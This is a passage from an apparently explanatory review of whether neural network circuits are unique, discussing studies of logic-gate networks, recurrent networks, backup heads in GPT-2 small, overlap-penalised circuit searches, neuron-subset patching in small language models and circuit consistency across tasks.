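Language models also reuse components, though this doesn't show that their circuits are unique. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024, reviewed by Bayat Makou and colleagues) found that Gemma 2B, a small Google model, uses very similar circuits in English and Spanish to make verbs agree with their subjects. In both languages, a single direction in the activations represents whether the subject is singular or plural and drives the agreement.

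The workshop paper, *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, reports that task complexity strongly predicts non-uniqueness, and that simpler tasks collapse networks to "one causal pathway with increasingly redundant circuits". This seems to conflict with the other study's result, in which requiring a network to do more reduced the number of explanations.

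Distinguishing pathways from circuits removes much of the conflict. On the most natural reading of the workshop paper's result, a simpler task leaves fewer pathways but more circuits. Méloux and colleagues counted explanations, not pathways, and also found more of them when the network had less to learn. The ten-edge example shows how both can happen. A simple task may need only a short pathway, which leaves many edges unused, so many circuits pass. A harder task may use most of the edges but divide them between two pathways, which gives fewer circuits but more pathways. This would fit both results, but nobody has shown that it happened in the trained networks.

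The two studies also made the tasks more demanding in different ways. Learning four gates at once differs from learning one complicated function because the gates can share steps. For example, a network that computes OR and AND can combine them to compute XOR. Adding gates like these may give the neurons clearer roles without making the hardest computation any harder.

### Comparing separately trained networks

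Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied many of the same conditions on a larger scale, but they compared whole networks with each other instead of comparing circuits within one network. They trained 3,400 recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry the activations of their hidden neurons forward:

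*h*ₜ = tanh(*W*ₕ*h*ₜ₋₁ + *W*ₓ*x*ₜ + *b*)

Here *h*ₜ is the list of hidden activations at step *t*, *x*ₜ is the input at that step, *W*ₕ and *W*ₓ are matrices of weights, and *b* is a list of constants. The function tanh keeps every activation between −1 and 1.

Each network learned one of four tasks from neuroscience. In the flip-flop task, a network has to remember the last nonzero signal on each of several channels. In delayed discrimination, it receives two pulses separated by a gap and has to output which was larger. The other two tasks were generating a sine wave at a given frequency and tracking a position from speed and direction.

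Huang and colleagues trained the networks in groups of 50 with different random starting weights, then measured how much the members of each group differed. They call this variation solution degeneracy and measure it at three levels. For the weights, they used the distance

*d*(*W*₁, *W*₂) = min over *P* of ‖*W*₁ − *P*ᵀ*W*₂*P*‖

where *W*₁ and *W*₂ are the hidden-to-hidden weights of two networks and *P* renumbers the neurons of the second. Renumbering neurons doesn't change what a network computes, so the formula uses whichever numbering makes the two networks look most alike. For the dynamics, meaning how the hidden activations change over time, they fitted a linear rule to each network that predicts its next state, and compared the rules after rotating them into the best match. For behaviour, they measured how much the networks' errors varied on unfamiliar inputs, such as sequences twice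 as long as those in training.

Researchers made the networks' tasks harder by adding channels, lengthening the gap between the pulses, and requiring the networks to report the size of the difference between the pulses as well as its sign. Each change made the dynamics and behaviour more similar across networks but the weights more different. The similar dynamics support the contravariance principle, an earlier proposal by Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins that harder tasks leave fewer possible solutions.

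In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, a plain-language account of the study, Huang and Rajan (2026) suggest that the weights diverge because solutions to a harder task are more spread out among the possible weight settings. Harder tasks also require more feature learning, in which training reshapes the network's internal features instead of relying on the random ones it started with. Each network therefore moves further from its own starting point. When Huang and colleagues increased feature learning directly, the dynamics again became more similar and the weights more different.

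These results matter for circuits because researchers can describe a circuit by its connections or by the computation it performs. In the same networks, harder tasks would seem to make the solution less unique if researchers compared connections, but more unique if they compared dynamics. The conditions Huang and colleagues tested also did not constrain the geometry of the networks' activations in the same way as their dynamics, even though both are measures of activity.

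### Do the studies measure the same thing?

The studies disagree most clearly about the effect of width. Huang and colleagues found that wider networks were more similar in weights, dynamics and behaviour, while the two studies of logic gates found more explanations in wider networks.

| Study | What it compares | Effect of wider layers | Effect of a more demanding task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Méloux and colleagues | explanations of one network | more explanations | fewer explanations when the network learns more gates |
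| *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* | equivalent circuits in one network | more circuits | less uniqueness; simpler tasks leave one pathway |
| Huang and colleagues | separately trained networks | more similar networks | more similar dynamics, less similar weights |

Both findings about width can be true. Suppose 50 wide networks all learn the same mechanism, and each spreads every step over many neurons that do nearly the same job. This redundancy would make the networks look alike, because small differences between neurons average out. It would also give each network many circuits, because many different subsets of those neurons are enough to produce the behaviour.

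The effect of width also depends on what else researchers hold constant. Widening a network tends to reduce feature learning, which can make the dynamics less consistent. Huang and colleagues found the benefit of width after adjusting training to keep feature learning constant. The two studies also tested different ranges, with Méloux and colleagues using two to five neurons per layer and Huang and colleagues using widths from 32 to 512.

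The effect of sparsity also differed between the studies. In the recurrent networks, both an L1 penalty and a penalty that simplifies the weight matrix as a whole reduced variation at all three levels. The effect was weak in the logic-gate networks, but the results are compatible because a penalty can lead separate networks to the same solution without removing the spare edges inside each one.

Huang and colleagues trained every network on a task to the same error threshold and stopped soon afterwards. This keeps differences in performance from distorting the comparison, but it leaves open whether stopping earlier or later would affect uniqueness.

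Huang and Rajan recommend larger networks, regularisation or harder tasks to researchers who want to find mechanisms that networks have in common. This helps researchers who can train many networks and want to know how a task is usually solved. But alignment researchers often have to explain one existing model, and knowing that 50 similar models would share its dynamics doesn't identify its circuit. Networks with similar dynamics can also behave differently on new inputs. Stronger feature learning made the networks' dynamics more alike but their errors on longer sequences more varied, possibly because the networks had overfitted the training sequences.

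### From small networks to language models

Language models are far wider than these networks and learn far more tasks. If the results on logic gates carried over directly, the extra width would mean more circuits, while the extra tasks would mean fewer. The small networks don't show which effect would be stronger in a large model. It would therefore be a mistake to extrapolate from 910,000 interpretations to a far larger number for GPT-2 small, or to assume that a language model has only one circuit per task because it learns many tasks.

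The problem also occurs in language models. Chen and colleagues found circuits in language models that perform well but overlap little, and Bayat Makou and colleagues found structurally different circuits that can replace one another in Pythia, a family of openly available language models. The arithmetic of idle edges also applies to networks of any size.

The effect of language model size is less clear. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports a trade-off between how consistently a model uses the same circuit across examples of a task and how much that circuit differs from the circuits for other tasks. The paper leaves open whether this trade-off would persist in larger models, which might have enough capacity for circuits that are both consistent and distinct. Its tasks also don't include writing longer text or multi-step reasoning, so it can't show whether the effects of complexity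 in small networks extend to the kinds of behaviour that alignment researchers care about most.

The same study suggests that a factor unrelated to training also matters, namely the size of the parts from which researchers build the circuit. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks were far more consistent across examples than circuits made of features. Feature circuits were in turn more consistent than circuits of individual neurons on five of six tasks. Larger parts allow fewer possible circuits, which may explain some of this consistency. But even when the circuits for different examples contain the same blocks, what happens inside those blocks may differ.

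## Different circuits for the same task in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, so evidence that a task has several circuits must come from other experiments. Some of the earliest evidence came from trying to break a known circuit.

### Backup heads and the hydra effect

Wang and colleagues disabled the three Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small and saw backup heads take over. They then repeated their path patching on the damaged model and selected the eight heads that now had the largest direct effect on the answer. In the undamaged model, four of these Backup Name Mover Heads already behaved much like Name Movers. Two others copied both names equally, and the last two copied the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. They suspected that the backups come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so rewards it for working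 without them, but they did not test this.

McGrath and colleagues described similar compensation in 2023. They named it the hydra effect, in which another component takes over the function of an important head or layer after someone ablates it.

Backup components alone don't show that an undamaged model has several circuits for a task, because a backup may do little, or do something else, until the main component fails. Wang and colleagues describe a different case, in which a model runs two identical circuits in parallel and answers correctly if either succeeds. Chen and colleagues argue that real language models are closer to this case, with several different circuits for the same task all active in normal operation.

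### Searching for a circuit that avoids the last one

Chen and colleagues developed Overlap-Aware Sheaf Repulsion to find such circuits. They use "sheaf" to mean a circuit that can do the task when every edge outside it is set to zero. The method extends DiscoGP, a 2025 circuit discovery method that learns which edges to keep, as Edge Pruning does.

1. Give every edge *e* a trainable score *l*ₑ. The sigmoid function σ turns this score into a number between 0 and 1, which acts roughly as the chance of keeping the edge.
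2. Train the scores and leave the model's weights alone. At each step, add random noise to the scores, keep the edges that come out above 0.5 and set the rest to zero. The result is a first circuit, *R*.
3. Search again with an added penalty for choosing edges that are in *R*.
4. Repeat to find more circuits.

From the second search onwards, training minimises

*L* = *L*(fidelity) + *λ*ₛ*L*(sparsity) + *λ*꜀*L*(completeness) + *λ*ₒ*L*(overlap)

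The fidelity term is low when the circuit does the task well, and the completeness term is low when the rest of the network does it badly. The other two terms are sums over edges:

*L*(sparsity) = (1/|*E*|) × sum of σ(*l*ₑ) over all edges

*L*(overlap) = (1/|*E*|) × sum of σ(*l*ₑ) over the edges in *R*

|*E*| is the number of edges in the network, and the *λ* values weight the terms. Keeping any edge adds to the sparsity penalty, and keeping an edge from *R* also adds to the overlap penalty. The search can still reuse an edge from *R* if the edge improves the other terms enough.

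### Two circuits in GPT-2 small

On the indirect object task, the method found these two circuits:

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the rest of the network | 46.2% | 45.8% |

An answer counts as correct if the right name gets a higher probability than the repeated one, so guessing would score 50%. The circuits share 96 of the 2,351 edges that appear in either, an overlap of 4.1%.

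The two circuits share twice as many edges as expected by chance, although Chen and colleagues call the overlap close to chance. The network has 32,491 edges, so random sets of 1,158 and 1,289 edges would share on average 1,158 × 1,289 / 32,491 ≈ 46 edges, and almost never more than about 65. The circuits are very different, but both searches favoured some of the same edges.

This was also the least similar pair they found. When they ran DiscoGP twice without the overlap penalty, the two circuits overlapped by 18.5%. In a separate series with the penalty, the first two circuits shared 213 of 1,654 edges, or 12.9%. On eight other tasks, mostly about grammar, pairs found with the penalty overlapped by 5.1% to 11.0%, with accuracies from 91% to 100%.

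The circuits look more alike if one compares nodes. The nodes of A and B overlap by 64%, but each circuit contains around 70% of all nodes, so random sets of that size would overlap by about 54%. The two circuits mostly connect the same components in different ways. Shared components are also weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that circuits built from whole components overlap even between unrelated tasks.

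The accuracy of the rest of the network is harder to interpret. The edges outside A do worse than guessing, even though they include 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges and B alone gets every prompt right. Either B depends on some of the 96 edges it shares with A, or the roughly 30,000 other edges outside A interfere with it. If they interfere, the rest of the network may still contain another circuit for the task.

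This also weakens the claim that both circuits are active in normal operation. To test a circuit, Chen and colleagues set more than 96% of the network's edges to zero, which is far more damage than Wang and colleagues did when they exposed the backup heads. The test shows that A and B can each do the task alone, but not that the undamaged model relies on both.

### Twenty circuits with eleven edges in common

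Chen and colleagues then found 20 circuits for each task. On the indirect object task, the circuits averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 11 (0.15%) appeared in all 20. The researchers conclude that the circuits do not converge on a common core.

The 0.15% overlap is weaker evidence that the circuits differ than it seems, because adding a circuit can only shrink the set of edges common to all and enlarge the set found in at least one. Twenty random sets of this size would almost certainly have no edge in common, and together they would cover about 14,300 edges, nearly twice as many as the real circuits did. The number of common edges also stopped falling after the sixteenth circuit, staying at 11 for the last four.

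When Chen and colleagues ran those 11 edges alone, with every other edge set to zero, the model still got more than 90% of the prompts right. So the 20 circuits share a core that can do most of the task. This resembles the earlier ten-edge example, in which circuits with a small overlap all contained the same pathway. Chen and colleagues note that the extra edges may or may not contribute to what a circuit does.

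The same search on Pythia-160M, another small language model, gave 39 common edges out of 11,470. Those circuits were less accurate, at 80% on average.

### A circuit with three edges

Chen and colleagues next searched the 11 edges for the smallest subset that still worked. They found a chain of three edges with 86.7% accuracy:

input → first MLP layer → head 10.7 → output

Head 10.7 is one of the heads that Wang and colleagues call Negative Name Mover Heads, which lower the logit of the name they attend to. In the full model, it attends mostly to the correct name and so makes the right answer less likely. It is therefore surprising that this head is central to a circuit that gets the right answer.

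Zero ablation probably explains this. The chain supplies the information that the head copies, but not the inputs that determine where it attends. With those inputs at zero, the head would attend to every token equally. It would then lower the repeated name's score twice and the correct name's score only once, leaving the correct name ahead. If this is right, the three-edge circuit solves the task differently from the full model, and its accuracy is weak evidence of how GPT-2 small normally finds the answer.

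Chen and colleagues use the chain to argue that no edge is indispensable. Removing any one of its three edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. Since removing one edge already breaks the chain, the drop after the second removal must come from disrupting other paths that use the same edges.

The three edges seem much harder to do without as a group. When Chen and colleagues removed all three from the circuits they had found, average accuracy fell to 52.3%. When they barred the search from using the three edges, it found no circuit with accuracy above 80%.

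It did find good circuits without the three edges after Chen and colleagues split the task by the order of the names. The correct name always comes first in one half of the prompts, as in "Mary and John … John gave a drink to", and second in the other. But this split makes the task easier, because a circuit for the first half could output the first name without detecting that a name repeats. The new circuits therefore don't show that the three edges are unnecessary for the full task.

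Other work also finds that one task can involve several circuits. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), circuits found on one variant of a task often failed on another. One of the tasks was entity binding, which requires tracking which items in a prompt belong together. In Qwen2.5-7B, circuits for neighbouring positions in the prompt had an edge overlap of 60% to 76%, while those for the first and eighth positions had an overlap of 41%. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite similar results for different sentence templates in the indirect object task. In these cases, a model may use one circuit for each kind of prompt, which is different from having several circuits for the same prompt. Circuits with different edges may also carry out the same computation, a possibility discussed in the next section.

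### How much depends on zero ablation and accuracy

The results so far come from circuits tested with zero ablation and scored on whether they rank the right name above the wrong one. Both choices make it easier for different circuits to pass. A circuit that ranks the names correctly can still differ from the full model in its other predictions.

Chen and colleagues also repeated the indirect object searches with other methods. They varied only the order in which the algorithm visited the heads within each layer for ACDC, and the random seed for Edge Pruning.

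| Method | Ablation | What the search tries to preserve | Average edges | Average accuracy | Edges in every circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | resample | all next-token probabilities | 353 | 90.8% | 174 |
| ACDC | zero | all next-token probabilities | 2,195 | 87.5% | 302 |
| Edge Pruning | resample | all next-token probabilities | 499 | 97.0% | 226 |
| Edge Pruning | resample | the right answer | 320 | 98.7% | 35 |

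The ablation method and the objective each had a large effect on their own on how much of a circuit appeared in every run. For ACDC, 49% of an average circuit appeared in every run with resample ablation, compared with 14% with zero ablation. For Edge Pruning, the figure was 45% when the objective was to match all the model's predictions, compared with 11% when it was only to get the right answer.

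Chen and colleagues think the higher agreement in Edge Pruning is misleading because matching every prediction forces the search to keep edges that have nothing to do with the task. That is a fair concern if the goal is to find any small part of the model that can choose between two names. But if the goal is to explain how the model chooses, matching its full predictions is the better test, because a circuit that only has to choose correctly can use a different method from the model's, as the three-edge circuit seems to.

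Even the stricter searches found different circuits for the same task. The least similar pair from the stricter version of Edge Pruning overlapped by only 34%, though this is far above 4.1%. The differences therefore don't depend entirely on using zero ablation and accuracy, although the most striking numbers do.

Changing only the names in the prompts changed the circuit that EAP found. But these circuits did the task relatively poorly, so their instability is weaker evidence about whether good circuits are unique.

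### The counting argument

Chen and colleagues also prove a theorem about why a model might have many circuits with little overlap. The idea is that there are far more circuits than noticeably different outputs.

Suppose 20 edges each add a fixed amount between 0 and 100 to the score of the right answer. They form 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible circuits, whose totals all lie between 0 and 2,000. If differences smaller than 1 don't matter, there are about 2,000 distinguishable totals, each shared by an average of about 524 circuits. Only a limited number of circuits can closely resemble any given one, so if enough circuits share a total, at least two of them must overlap only slightly.

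The circuits can give the same answer as the full model without matching its logits exactly. If the right name's logit is 3.56 higher than the wrong name's, which is the average for GPT-2 small on this task, the right name stays ahead as long as each logit changes by less than 1.78.

The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- **Edges add up.** Removing an edge removes its contribution to the residual stream and puts a fixed value, normally zero, in its place. The proof leaves out the model's normalisation layers, which rescale activations.
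- **Contributions are nearly fixed.** An edge adds about the same amount to the output whichever other edges the circuit keeps.
- **The answer is secure.** The full model prefers its answer by at least some minimum margin on every prompt, and each circuit's logits stay within half that margin of the full model's.

The second assumption is doubtful for circuits like A and B, which drop more than 96% of the edges. For example, a Name Mover's contribution depends heavily on whether the S-Inhibition Heads are present to direct its attention.

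The third assumes part of what one would want to prove. Counting shows that many circuits must agree with each other, but they could all give the same wrong answer. The theorem assumes that they are also close to the full model.

The number of prompts also matters, because the example requires two circuits to match on only one. With two prompts, there are 2,000 × 2,000 = 4 million possible pairs of values, which is more than the number of circuits, so counting no longer guarantees that any two will match. Real networks have many more edges, but tasks also have many more prompts, and the number of possible combinations of values grows exponentially with the number of prompts. Matches could still be common if similar prompts produce similar totals. The theorem shows how a model could have many circuits for the same task, but experiments are needed to find out whether a particular model does.

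### The Lion King neurons

Ömer Tekin Yavuz's *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (November 2026) tests all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons.

The study responds to a demonstration by Goodfire, an interpretability company. Goodfire's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata, mainly argues that most neurons in modern language models have one main job. In one example, Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". Removing 18 neurons related to the film changes the answer to "Simba" and leaves "Scar" with a probability of 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers leaves that probability at 0.91.

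This shows that the group matters, but not whether all 18 neurons are necessary or whether others could have the same effect. Yavuz could not fit a 32-billion-parameter model into the available memory, and so investigated these questions with other neurons in smaller models.

### A group that passed the usual controls

In the first experiment, Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B ten two-option questions about capital cities and measured the margin, which is the logit difference between the right option and the wrong one. Yavuz chose 12 neurons whose removal seemed to lower the margin most.

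Setting all 12 neurons to zero lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the original 12 had nearly the same effect on rephrased questions, and it lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions. By the usual standards, these neurons would seem to help the model recall capitals.

But when Yavuz replaced their activations with those from other capital questions, the margin hardly changed. If the neurons had carried information about Paris, values from a question about another capital should have disrupted the answer. Their activations were almost the same for every question, typically varying by 0.12 around values of about 2.5.

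This is the problem with zero ablation described earlier. The model relies on a nearly constant signal that doesn't appear to contain anything about a particular capital and may support something that every question needs, such as answering with a letter. The comparison with random neurons could not reveal this because it tested only whether the chosen neurons mattered more than others. Replacing their activations with values from other questions tested what information the chosen neurons carried.

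### Subsets that each change the answer

The second experiment used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model first has to identify Simba, the bridge between the two steps, and then identify Scar as the killer of Simba's father. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, had already found small sets of neurons for the steps of a similar task, going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital.

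Yavuz wrote 20 of these chains and kept those that each model could answer. For each chain, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and patched in their activations from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" The answer counts as flipped if the model then prefers the bridge to the right answer.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
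| Chains flipped by all 12 neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Chains flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neurons in the smallest flipping subset | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Flipped chains with disjoint flipping subsets | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
| Median drop in margin, as a multiple of the original | 1.52 | 1.89 | 1.82 |

The full group of neurons was rarely needed to flip the answer. On the Lion King chain, four neurons were enough in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. In 17 of the 28 flipped chains, either of two subsets with no neurons in common could flip the answer.

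These 12 neurons were more specific than those in the capitals experiment. They had much less effect on other chains, with median drops of only 0.09 to 0.18 times the margin. But patching in activations from a different two-step question also lowered the margin substantially, so part of the effect comes from disrupting the right answer and doesn't depend on information about Simba.

Disjoint subsets can arise when many neurons contribute to a single mechanism, so finding them doesn't establish that there are separate mechanisms. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1. If the original margin is 3, any four neurons flip the answer, and the group contains three separate sets of four. If the original margin is 7 and the neurons' effects are unchanged, eight neurons are needed, and any two sets of eight must share at least four.

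The real effects were roughly additive, although a subset's effect tended to be somewhat smaller than the sum of its components' separate effects. If effects add, two disjoint subsets can both flip the answer only when the whole group lowers the margin by more than twice its original size. Qwen had the smallest median drop in margin and the fewest chains with disjoint subsets, which fits this explanation.

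It would also explain why Yavuz found disjoint flipping subsets more often when the model was less confident, as measured by the margin. They appeared in 13 of the 15 flipped chains with a margin below 4, compared with 4 of the 13 with a margin of 4 or more. This result is exploratory because Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing the results for Qwen. The questions with larger margins may also differ in other ways.

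Yavuz identified the disjoint subsets from the margins and did not check what answers the model would write with each one patched. On the Lion King chain in Qwen, Yavuz checked the answers for four of the four-neuron subsets. The model wrote "Simba" with each one patched, but all four subsets included the same two neurons.

All the counts depend on which 12 neurons Yavuz selected. Other neurons might produce the same flip, so finding no disjoint subsets within a group doesn't mean none exist in the model.

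Larger models may spread the work over more neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures how many neurons a model must keep on each token for its predictions to stay almost unchanged. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that models recall facts through several paths, and that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. A group of 12 or 18 neurons may therefore explain less in a large model than in the ones Yavuz tested.

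## When different circuits perform the same computation

Two circuits can perform the same computation even if they share few edges. Suppose a late head copies a name, and two earlier heads, A and B, both supply the information about which name to copy. A circuit that goes through A has different edges from one that goes through B, but the same explanation fits both. Low edge overlap therefore doesn't show that two circuits work differently, so researchers also have to compare what the circuits compute.

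### Copying rare and common words

Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the task the same and varied only how common the words were. Each prompt contains five unrelated words, a target word, ten distractor words and then the same five words again, so the correct next word is the target. All the words in a prompt come from the same one of four frequency bands, defined by how often words occur in Pythia's training text. A control condition mixes the bands in proportion to how often each word occurs.

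They searched for circuits with ACDC and resample ablation. To corrupt the prompts, they replaced the repeated five words with random words from the same band. They used five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and ran three searches per model in each of the five conditions, which gave 75 circuits.

| Model | Edge overlap, same band | Edge overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
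|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 79.5% | 76.3% | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 58.9% | 55.7% | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 44.6% | 43.0% | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 47.8% | 46.5% | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 38.5% | 36.6% | 88% | 86% |

A circuit from one band worked almost as well on the others, even though circuits from different bands shared slightly fewer edges than circuits from the same band. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were also bigger. A researcher who looked only at the edges might conclude that the models have a special mechanism for rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this mismatch between the circuits' edges and their performance phantom specialization.

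Circuits transferred better in one direction than the other, which the averages don't show. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two lower bands were right on 92.1% of prompts from the two higher bands, but circuits from the higher bands were right on only 71.7% of prompts from the lower bands. Circuit size may explain this difference, because the larger circuits contain most of the edges in the smaller ones.

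### The edges that most circuits share

To find out which edges matter, Bayat Makou and colleagues counted how many of the five conditions each edge appeared in. They call the edges found in all five the universal core. They ran the core alone, then added further edges from one band's circuit and measured how much accuracy improved:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the edges' own band

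An efficiency near 100% means that the added edges raise accuracy equally on every band, and one near 0% means that they raise it only on their own. In Pythia-1.4B, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and 73.3 on the others, an efficiency of 97%. The lowest efficiency was 81%, in Pythia-70M.

The paper describes the added edges as found in only one condition. But in all five models, adding them raised accuracy by the whole difference between the core and the full circuit. This suggests the researchers added everything outside the core, including edges found in two, three or four conditions. If so, the test shows that whole circuits transfer but doesn't isolate the edges unique to one band.

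In the models with more than 70M parameters, edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance, so the other edges contributed almost nothing. Only 1% to 2% of the edges unique to a band appeared in all three searches on that band, which suggests that ACDC kept most of them largely by chance.

The universal core also contains a known copying mechanism. Previous-token heads record which word came before each word. Induction heads use that record to find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy the word that followed it. In Pythia-1.4B, all 25 heads with the attention pattern typical of induction belong to the core.

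The universal core alone was right on only 12.4% of prompts in Pythia-1.4B. If two edges can replace each other, some searches keep one and some keep the other, so neither appears in every circuit. This may also be why the circuits that Chen and colleagues found by penalising overlap share so few edges.

A small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points remained on a circuit's own band. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to resample ablation because it disappeared under zero ablation. However, zero ablation reduced accuracy in the three largest models to almost zero, so no advantage could have appeared there. Under mean ablation, the advantage in those models was 5 to 7 points but not statistically significant. A small real difference between the bands therefore remains possible.

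They repeated the main tests on a second task, in which the model chooses "is" or "are" to agree with a subject despite a nearer noun of the opposite number. Transfer efficiency was 94% to 99% across the three bands they could match for word length. The circuits for rare words were not consistently larger this time, and the asymmetry between rare and common words reversed in four of the five models. This supports the idea that circuit size caused the original asymmetry.

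### Swapping activations between bands

Bayat Makou and colleagues also used interchange interventions, which don't depend on the circuits that ACDC found. They copied the residual stream at the last position of a prompt from one band into a prompt from another. The swap succeeded if the model then gave the first prompt's target word. In models above 70M parameters, at least 94% of swaps succeeded, and the success rates for swaps between bands and within a band differed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

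These figures come from the layer where swapping worked best, which was at or near the end of the network. By then, the residual stream probably contains the answer, so the swap could succeed even if the model found the two answers in different ways. The result shows that the model represents the answer in the same form for rare and common words. Swapping an intermediate result, such as the position of the earlier occurrence, would give more evidence about how the model finds the answer.

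### A control with two different rules

If the transfer test could never detect separate mechanisms, its results would mean little. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determines which rule applies:

- **Copying.** Find the earlier occurrence of the last token and give the token that followed it.
- **Recall.** Ignore the rest of the prompt and give the answer that a fixed table, memorised in training, assigns to the last token.

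Seven models learned both rules. Before searching for circuits, the researchers checked whether the rules used different components. In one model, ablating the attention heads after the first layer reduced copying accuracy from 100% to 0% and left recall at 100%. Ablating the MLPs in the same layers reduced recall to 20% and left copying at 99%. Six of the seven models passed this check.

In those six, circuits for the same rule had an average edge overlap of 78.9% and transferred almost perfectly between sets of prompts. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 21.1%, compared with 14.1% expected from their sizes alone. Transfer efficiency between the rules was −5.6%, so the edges found for one rule did not help with the other.

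The control shows that the method can detect two mechanisms when one relies on attention and the other on MLPs. Mechanisms that use the same heads in different ways would be harder to detect. ACDC also keeps or removes an edge at every position in the prompt at once, so two mechanisms that use the same edges at different positions could look identical.

### Evaluating components or connections

The accuracy of a circuit also depends on what researchers leave intact when they run it alone. In evaluation by connection, only the circuit's own edges carry clean activations. In evaluation by component, any component with at least one outgoing edge in the circuit sends clean activations along all its outgoing edges. For example, if a circuit includes the edge from head A to head B but not the one from A to head C, evaluation by component still lets A's clean output reach C.

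Bayat Makou and colleagues evaluated the universal core both ways:

| Model | Full circuit, by connection | Core, by connection | Core, by component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 41.7% | 29.5% | 51.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.2% | 61.8% | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410M | 96.4% | 51.4% | 98.9% |
| Pythia-1B | 93.1% | 41.7% | 99.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 87.9% | 12.4% | 97.4% |

In Pythia-1.4B, keeping all of a component's outgoing connections raised accuracy by 85 percentage points. In every model, the core scored higher when evaluated by component than the full circuit did when evaluated by connection, even though the core lacks connections that the task needs. Evaluating by component can therefore make an incomplete circuit look almost perfect.

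Most circuit studies evaluate circuits by component. Wang and colleagues, for instance, left all of the heads' connections in place when they tested their indirect object circuit. That is a reasonable way to test whether those heads are sufficient, but it doesn't test the connections drawn between them. The evidence for those connections comes from path patching.

### Consistency and specificity

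A circuit that passes a sufficiency test may still explain little about a particular task. Its parts may change from one example to the next, or the model may use the same parts for everything. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measures both problems. A circuit is consistent if most of the same parts recur across examples of a task. It is specific if removing it harms performance on its own task more than removing other tasks' circuits does.

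The study covers addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects, questions about the colours of objects, and easy and hard science questions. Its five models are Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with and without instruction tuning, and Qwen3-4B. For each of 1,000 examples per task, the researchers kept the 10% of nodes with the highest attribution scores. The task's circuit consists of the nodes kept in at least half of the examples.

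They scored the nodes with EAP-IG and with relevance patching (RelP), which calculates the gradients differently.

| Parts of the circuit | Scoring method | Median share of an example's circuit that the task circuit covers | Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
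| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of whole components were consistent but hardly specific. Using neurons instead made them specific, but they were no longer consistent. Sparse features didn't solve this problem, since feature circuits in Gemma-2-2B were about as specific as neuron circuits and nearly as inconsistent.

The MLP blocks explain much of the result for whole components. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks and 208 attention heads, and an example's circuit contains about 23 of these 234 components. With EAP-IG, over 93% of the components in the Gemma task circuits were MLP blocks. Each circuit must therefore have included most of the model's MLP blocks, and removing them would damage performance on almost any task.

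Neuron circuits can have low consistency even if the model solves each example the same way, because neurons that do the same job can replace one another, and a neuron that appears in 49% of the examples doesn't count toward consistency. On four of the six tasks, removing the few neurons that did recur clearly did more damage than removing random neurons.

The scoring method affected the circuits more than the task did. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by 23% on average, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%. Neither figure shows whether the circuits perform the same computation, because the study didn't test whether a circuit found on one example works on another.

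### Families of prompts

Circuits for individual prompts can still follow a pattern. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces one circuit per prompt with a method called ACC++. The method starts with the components that directly affect the answer. For each attention head among them, it removes contributions from earlier outputs until the head's attention to a token falls below a threshold, which identifies the outputs that made the head attend there. It then repeats the process on the heads that produced those outputs. This explains why heads attend where they do, which attribution graphs with frozen attention leave out.

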